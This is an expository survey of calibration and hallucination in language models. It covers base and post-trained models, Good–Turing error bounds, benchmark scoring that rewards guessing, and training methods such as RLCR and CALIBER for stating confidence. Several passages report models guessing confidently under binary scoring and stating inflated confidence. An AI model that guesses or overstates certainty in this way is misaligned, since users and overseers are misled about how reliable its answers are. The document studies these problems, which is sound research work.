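OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. Its two graphs, reprinted in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), plot confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made the calibration worse. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions from US medical licensing exams. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with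 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their post-trained models looked miscalibrated, but that just changing the temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the higher probability to 0.81. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's choice and its accuracy don't change.

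Developers usually need answers already marked right or wrong to find the best temperature. In one test from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), a temperature fitted to such answers cut the ECE from 21.8% to 4.1%. When there are no marked answers, the paper proposes using the base model's confidence to correct the post-trained model's.

Temperature scaling can't change a probability of exactly 1, because it raises probabilities to a power, and 1 to any power is still 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini returned a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A more elaborate correction kept GPT-4o's ECE below 5% on every test. But any correction that uses only the raw number gives all the answers at 1.0 the same new value, so it can't show a user which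 of them to check.

### Confidence in a meaning

Lettered options avoid the problem of different wordings, but people rarely supply options when they ask a question. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore tested the calibration of semantic confidence, the share of a model's answers that have its most common meaning. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, with five worked examples in the prompt, and usually had another model reduce each answer to a short standard form so that they could group the answers by meaning. (Semantic entropy, another measure, uses such groups to describe how widely the answers spread.)

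The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (primary-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning.

Base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated in nearly every test, on mathematics as well as facts. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated about as well as large ones, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. A small model can get most of SimpleQA wrong and still be calibrated if its answers vary enough that its confidence is also low. The researchers checked each question set separately, so overconfidence and underconfidence could cancel out only within a set.

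### Why low loss leads to calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this result through the loss that pretraining minimises. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that meaning by 0.64, and rescaling so that everything sums to 1, would lower the confidence to 60%. The part of the average loss that depends on this confidence would fall from

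−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

Training exists to find such improvements. A base model that has nearly reached its minimum loss should therefore have no easy correction of this kind left. In general, if a small adjustment w raises the log-probability of the favoured meaning before rescaling, then

slope of the loss in w = confidence − accuracy

The slope here is confidence minus accuracy, 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so lowering the confidence reduces the loss. The slope is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction based on its confidence would lower the loss.

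The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that the model learns every correction that is easy to learn during training. The model produces one token at a time, so to make its "Paris" answers less likely overall, it must adjust its first token, before the wording is set. It can do that easily only if it can already predict how its answers will divide between meanings, though it doesn't need to predict which meaning is right. The researchers prove weaker versions of these two steps and rely on experiments for the rest.

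In one experiment, researchers added a small set of parameters to Qwen2.5 base models and trained these parameters to predict the model's distribution of answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. Models that learned to predict this distribution well were also better calibrated. A developer could use this test to anticipate poor calibration on questions without an answer key, because it doesn't use the correct answers.

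A model with low loss can still repeat misconceptions that are common in its training data, because the loss only measures how well the model predicts text. Calibration describes groups of answers, so a well-calibrated model can still produce associated hallucinations that token probability doesn't reveal.

### How instruction tuning and reasoning break the match

The explanation applies only to training with the cross-entropy loss. Reinforcement learning rewards good responses instead, and as the biased coin example showed, a model can get the most reward by always giving the most likely answer. Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

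Post-training can preserve a model's calibration or damage it, depending on the training objective. Among three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were reasonably well calibrated. Both had learned by minimising cross-entropy. The third version, trained further with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, was significantly miscalibrated.

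When a model writes out its reasoning, known as chain-of-thought, it often can't predict its final answer to a hard mathematics problem until it has done the work. It therefore can't easily adjust the probability of that answer from the first token, so the argument for calibration no longer applies.

Base models that reasoned were underconfident on both mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at a problem end in "18" and the other 20 end in various mistakes, the confidence in "18" is 60%. But if the most common answer is almost always right on such problems, the accuracy is close to 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so a user can't correct for reasoning by always raising or lowering the confidence by a fixed amount.

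### A minimum error rate for rare facts

Calibration can require a model to make errors. Kalai and Vempala showed this for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A reader who has never seen the year can't work it out. Sums are different because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new numbers.

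The argument starts with a way to estimate how much a corpus leaves out. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about a few celebrities, and the other 200 are each about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. If one mention is removed at random, the chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't contain that person's birthday is 200/1,000, or 20%. So if the same sources produced one more mention, there should also be about a 20% chance that it would be about a new person.

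This is Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If p(i) is the chance that a random mention concerns person i, and the corpus has N mentions, then

expected singleton rate = Σ p(i) × (1 − p(i))^(N−1)

expected share of unseen facts = Σ p(i) × (1 − p(i))^N

Both sums run over all people, and each person's terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p(i), which is close to 1 for anyone rarely mentioned. The singleton rate is the number of people mentioned once divided by the total number of mentions. In the example it is 20%, even though the 200 people mentioned once may be most of the people in the corpus.

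Now ask a base model for birthdays, choosing people as often as the corpus mentions them. About 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. If the training text always answers such questions with a date, a calibrated base model will do so too. Names don't reveal birthdays, so it can only guess, and a guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times out of 365. The error rate is then

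0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 0.199

The model could have memorised a birthday that appears only once, so it won't necessarily get that birthday wrong. The number of these singletons indicates how many other facts are missing. The risk of error also varies between questions rather than being 20% for each. Under ideal conditions, it is almost zero for the celebrities and almost 100% for people the corpus leaves out.

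Kalai and colleagues gave a more general proof in their 2025 preprint, as did Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*. They compare producing true statements with recognising them. Their recognition test consists half of true statements and half of random false ones, and it treats the model as accepting any statement with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false answers to a question. They prove that

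error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. This difference should be small in a base model, because otherwise a simple rescaling would lower the loss.

For birthdays, |E| is 364. A model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the test rejects the true birthdays of all unseen people. These make up 20% of the true half, or 10% of the whole test, and doubling this gives 20%. The two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", make the subtraction 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

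When the researchers apply this to N training examples of arbitrary facts with a singleton rate sr, they find that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 19%. With a million examples it is 8%, and with 10,000 it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The usual summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors, leaves out the adjustments for the number of examples and for calibration. A calibrated model can provably keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so the bound is tight for a very large corpus.

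### The assumptions behind the bound

The bound holds even if the training data has no errors, and false text should only raise the error rate. The theorem assumes that training examples are independent, that questions follow the same distribution as the corpus, and that each fact has one right answer, chosen at random and written in one way. Users who ask mostly about obscure people will see more errors than you would expect from the singleton rate.

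The bound is uninformative when every fact appears many times. Nearly all country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Published papers should also have a low singleton rate, because authors list them on websites and other papers cite them, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to imperfect models, which store titles less reliably than a database would. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall far more references correctly.

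*Innovation* (2026) identifies a weakness in the original theorem. Without an assumed limit on how much the probabilities of unseen facts can differ, one of the terms that the bound subtracts grows with the corpus, so the bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the statements repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Perfect calibration would give a slope twice as steep, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The exact numbers varied so much between kinds of model that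 Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect.

Deliberately miscalibrating models also reduced hallucinations. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples concentrated probability on those facts and cut hallucination by up to 40%, without lowering accuracy. In fine-tuned language models, the reduction was significant in six of eight settings.

The bound does not prevent a model from avoiding errors by abstaining. A model that answers every question about a birthday with "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text always gives a date, δ is 1 for this model and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a question-and-answer database joined to a calculator, which never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to anything else. In a talk about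 the work, co-author Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

Calibration in the theorem means that the model's output matches the training text, including how often the text declines to answer. An assistant that abstains whenever it is unsure isn't calibrated in this sense, but the answers it gives at 90% confidence may well be right 90% of the time. A model can therefore avoid hallucinations and still have calibrated confidence in that ordinary sense.

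The blogger russabbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, objects that the theory confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. Pretraining indeed never labels a statement as valid, but the proof doesn't need it to, because it only compares the model's probabilities with labels that the researchers supply. The objection is stronger against the informal claim that the theorem identifies the source of hallucinations, because the theorem covers only some of their causes. InfoQ (2025) reports disagreement about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues avoid that dispute by proving their result for any choice of which statements count as errors, but anyone measuring a hallucination rate still has to choose a definition.

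### Why models keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that, even if post-training can teach models to abstain, they still guess because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses someone's birthday then has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but no chance if it abstains. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores, so they favour models that guess.

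The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If an answer has a probability p of being right, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero. The expected score for answering is above zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

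Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The last two rows below apply the penalty rule to their results:

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Average score with a penalty of 1 | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| Average score with a penalty of 3 | −0.46 | −2.10 |

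o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told that errors carried no penalty and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. Much of the original difference in accuracy therefore came from o4-mini guessing more often.

The researchers want tests to state the penalty in each question so that a model can adapt to it. They tried this on four models, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Each cell gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

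| Model | No penalty, scoring unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard, and it helped Grok 4 the most.

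Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their proposal. Users seldom say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that abstains at the right times when a test states the penalty for errors may not do so in normal use. The proposal treats all errors as equally bad, although a wrong weight limit for a lift is worse than a wrong guess at an acronym. It also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1921".

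The rule also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. With a penalty of 3, its confidence implies an average score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it will answer, but its actual average will be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Further training on such scores could lower its confidence in the whole group, but to drop only the wrong answers, it would need a signal that distinguishes them from the right ones.

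## Stated confidence: what models say about their own certainty

The simplest way to look for a sign that an answer is right is to ask the model how sure it is. The replies are somewhat informative, but most models give high numbers that change too little between easy and hard questions. Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately, but the numbers remain much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

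### How to ask, and why the reply might be informative

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, as a phrase such as "fairly sure", or as a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. They can ask before or after the model answers. If they use phrases, they have to decide what number each one stands for. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) spaced seven phrases evenly from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". This puts "high" at 0.83, but a model may not use the word that way.

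A model produces a stated confidence such as "90%" in the same way as any other text. In pretraining it learns how people write about certainty. This may help a little, since people hedge more on some subjects than on others, but the model may be more or less accurate on a subject than the people who wrote about it. For the stated number to track the model's own accuracy, training has to link it to something inside the model that differs between right and wrong answers. A reward based only on correctness doesn't create this link, because it is the same whatever number the model states. Preference tuning may even make matters worse. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the reward models used in this tuning often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

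According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty. These two early findings are compatible, since stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be too high.

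Reasoning has since made it harder to interpret comparisons between stated confidence and token probability. If a model has already written "therefore the answer is C", the token "C" that follows is almost certain, even if the reasoning was wrong. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, noted this problem when they compared the two measures in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Both measures had a similar ECE, and stated confidence was often slightly better.

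Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a large difference in the other direction. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, reading each answer from the probabilities of the option letters. They also asked each model about all four options in turn. The table gives the ECE, averaged over the six models:

| Measure of confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in a chat |
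|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the option | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Part of the gap comes from the design of the test. The probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 1, but a model can state 80% confidence in every option, even though three are wrong. Users normally ask only about the answer the model has given, so these figures probably exaggerate the error they would see. The test design doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because P(True) also rates each option separately and was much better calibrated than the stated numbers.

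### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

The average hides what psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they scored 58.6% on average, and underconfident on science trivia and school reading tests, where they did very well. The only exception was the small Llama 3.1 8B.

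The researchers made this comparison between question sets after the fact, and the sets differ in more than difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, they built a test, LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US life tables supply the actual probability. When the range narrowed from 20 years to 1, the actual probability fell from 92.0% to 9.6%, but average stated confidence fell only from 80.5% to 34.2%.

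Stated confidence that varies too little between easy and hard questions will produce the hard-easy effect even if it isn't too high on average. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones right, an average of 70% over equal numbers of each. If its stated confidence also averages 70% but varies only half as much as its accuracy, it will state 82.5% on the easy questions and 57.5% on the hard ones. It is then underconfident by 12.5 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 12.5 points on the hard ones.

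Models marketed for reasoning did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models:

| Result on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence stated as a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

Difficulty here is 100% minus the chance that the best possible guess is correct. A value of 1 in the second row would mean that stated confidence did not change with difficulty, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996.

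The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the two groups differ in other ways. LifeEval also tests estimates of a real-world probability, which a model may be able to work out from life tables in its training data. A model that does this well could still be overconfident about whether it remembers an obscure birthday. The researchers kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. They also dropped 54 hedged replies such as "maybe", which a user might have found helpful.

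### High numbers that hardly vary

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) asked four models to reason about each question, then give an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Each model answered 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for 24,000 trials in total.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
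| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence had almost no correlation with whether it was right (0.01), and the highest correlation for any model was 0.18. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 stated about 88% confidence on both MMLU, where it got 80% right, and TriviaQA, where it got 46% right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a similar pattern in five models on 10,000 reasoning problems, with most confidence values above 0.90 despite large differences in accuracy.

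Much of Kimi K2's apparent overconfidence may be a scoring error. On HellaSwag, which offers four possible endings for each passage, the model scored 6.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so a program may have misread many of its answers. The paper also reports impossible standard deviations for the confidence scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gives 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 86.0 can't have a standard deviation above about 35.

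Ghosh and Panday's data give little support for their comparison to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves. Three of the four models stated an average confidence between 95% and 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was bound to be widest for the model with the lowest accuracy. A model that wrote "97%" after every answer would show the same pattern without judging its own ability.

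### Whose answer the model is rating

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in the model's reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. On MMLU, the six post-trained models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 18 points when they stated a percentage and by 27 when they chose a phrase.

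Presenting the answer as the user's therefore improved calibration, lowering the average ECE by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The paper's claimed improvement of "up to 26%" refers to the last figure, which is an absolute drop in ECE, not a reduction by about a quarter. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA, and MMLU questions without answer options, though it was usually smaller. In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the ECE fell by 0.08 to 0.11.

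The direction of the difference is surprising because models tend to agree with their users, which should favour the user's answer. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own reply as one it had reason to give. That would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in the MMLU test the researchers put each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, including those it would have rejected. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one, "the answer" in the other), which may account for some of the difference.

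A user can apply the finding by pasting an answer into a new chat and asking how likely it is to be right. This mostly lowers the stated confidence, which helps if it was too high. How much it helps to identify errors is less clear. The researchers generally saw no clear separation between confidence in right and wrong answers. But the inflation was most noticeable for some wrong answers, which received confidence near 0% when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

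### Abstention in newer models

Some results for newer models measure abstention instead of stated confidence. The two are related, since declining to answer signals that the model's chance of being right is too low. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

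*Behold Mythos!* describes a similar trade-off in Claude Fable 5. The model ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but 15th on a measure of how often models admit ignorance or refuse instead of answering wrongly. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. It answers wrongly on three quarters of the 40 questions it doesn't get right. A second model that gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 45 answers wrongly on only a quarter of the 60 it doesn't get right.

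Such figures also depend on how the developer ran the test. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which should give these details, does not always explain them properly. OpenAI said in its announcement that the scores it reported were the model's highest at any effort setting, so users who choose a lower setting may get different results.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

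Developers can train a model to state better numbers. Lin, Hilton and Evans did this in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples whose confidence matched its measured accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead changed the reward in reinforcement learning, a method they call RLCR. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

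reward = y − (q − y)²

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

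The term (q − p)² is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, and it lowers the expected reward otherwise. For p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, stating 0.9 gives 0.45, and stating 1 gives 0.40. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs the correctness term because the squared error alone would favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, reported accurately, would receive an average penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would receive none. Even with the correctness term, replacing the squared error with the logarithmic penalty from pretraining could cause the same problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported accurately, would receive an average reward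 of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with passages of text. For many questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer, so that the model had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

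| Training and signal | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

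After training with the correctness reward alone, stated confidence was no better than guessing at ranking answers. RLCR greatly improved calibration and ranking. Accuracy was almost the same on familiar questions (62.1%, against 63.0%) and slightly higher on unfamiliar ones. Token probability still ranked answers best on familiar questions, but it did worse than RLCR elsewhere. On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model's expected calibration error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

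The training reward affects calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on familiar questions from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even when it didn't write the analysis.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a rearranged form of the same reward and cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 on factual questions, while accuracy rose slightly. By their count, strongly overconfident mistakes fell from 88.6% to 3.9% of all errors. They also looked inside the model at the point where it writes its confidence as a number. Before training, right and wrong answers both led mostly to high digits. Afterwards, many wrong answers led to low ones, although the model's internal representations had changed little. Guo and colleagues conclude that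 the training sharpens a signal the pretrained model already had. Their evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't prove that the original signal was enough to produce the new numbers.

They also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it is unsure. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and none with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, using it pays when

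3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

which means when p is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. A user who checked only the marked answers would still miss two errors in five.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model reasons about a problem, it can only estimate how likely it is to solve it. Afterwards, it can also take its actual solution into account. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained models to state their confidence as a number both before and after reasoning, with a different target for each. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for every attempt. The target after reasoning is 1 for the six right answers and 0 for the two wrong ones.

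They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, which state only one confidence number. With the smaller model, CALIBER's ECE on new mathematics problems was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best of the other methods. The table gives the ECE and then the AUROC for the larger model. CoCA-lite states its confidence only before reasoning, and CALIBER's scores are for its second number.

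| Method | Mathematics | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.029, 0.81 | 0.144, 0.81 | 0.437, 0.67 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.023, 0.51 | 0.183, 0.50 | 0.756, 0.49 |
| CALIBER | 0.022, 0.80 | 0.111, 0.86 | 0.399, 0.67 |

CoCA-lite is almost perfectly calibrated on the mathematics problems, but its confidence is little help in finding errors. Finlay and colleagues think its stated confidence is nearly the same every time, close to its overall accuracy. CALIBER avoids this but is still badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where all the methods got only about 5% of the answers right.

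Swapping the two targets raised the expected calibration error on every unfamiliar test for both models, although the smaller model became slightly better calibrated on mathematics. The difference between the two numbers is informative but small. On unfamiliar tests, the smaller model on average raised its confidence by 5 points after reasoning to a right answer and lowered it by 4 points after reasoning to a wrong one.

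### When a model starts with only high numbers

CALIBER needed an extra stage of training because the first number otherwise settled on a handful of values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that a similar problem limits RLCR and related methods. Before this kind of training, fewer than 5% of the answers they sampled from three open models had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model states, so a model that almost never states 0.3 has little chance to learn when it should.

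They show this with the gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards each number. If the model states the value c(i) with probability π(i), then

gradient for c(i) = π(i) × (expected reward of c(i) − average expected reward)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and can state only 0.95 or 0.30 as its confidence. Counting only the squared-error part of the reward, stating 0.95 earns −0.63 on average and stating 0.30 earns −0.21. If the model states 0.30 half the time, the gradient towards 0.30 is 0.5 × (−0.21 + 0.42), or about 0.11. If it states 0.30 only 1% of the time, the gradient is about 0.004, roughly 25 times smaller, even though 0.30 still earns the higher reward.

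A Qwen3-8B model trained with RLCR, which includes a reward for calibration, also showed the hard-easy effect. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Wang and colleagues propose first fine-tuning the model on a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target confidence for an answer is halfway between its score and the model's success rate on the question. If the model solves a question 20% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.6 and wrong ones get 0.1, so the average target across all the answers is still 0.2. They then balance the examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns to state its confidence from all the answers but learns the reasoning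 only from the right ones.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The extra stage helped with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. But they go too far in saying that RLCR merely moves probability between a few high values without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. They base this on a training run in which the AUROC didn't rise, although their own benchmark results show a clear gain over the untrained model, from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics.

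The scale on which a model states its confidence also affects its calibration. With the extra fine-tuning, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 on mathematics when the model could state any whole percentage, 0.14 when it gave a digit from 0 to 9, and 0.16 when it chose between low, medium and high.

### Whether the number expresses a belief

All of these studies judge stated confidence by how well it predicts correctness. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether it also reveals the model's credence, or degree of belief. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. They find it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and warn that even if models do, current methods may not detect them.

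Keeling and Street's objection to stated confidence starts from the random choice of tokens. A model with a credence of 0.75 might write "75%" on one occasion and "90%" on another, so whether the stated figure matches the credence is partly chance. Averaging many replies could reduce this problem, as it does for a thermometer with random errors. But the spread of the replies depends on settings that the user chooses, such as the sampling temperature. They suggest standard settings to avoid distortion, and add that there is still no good account of why the replies should reflect a credence at all.

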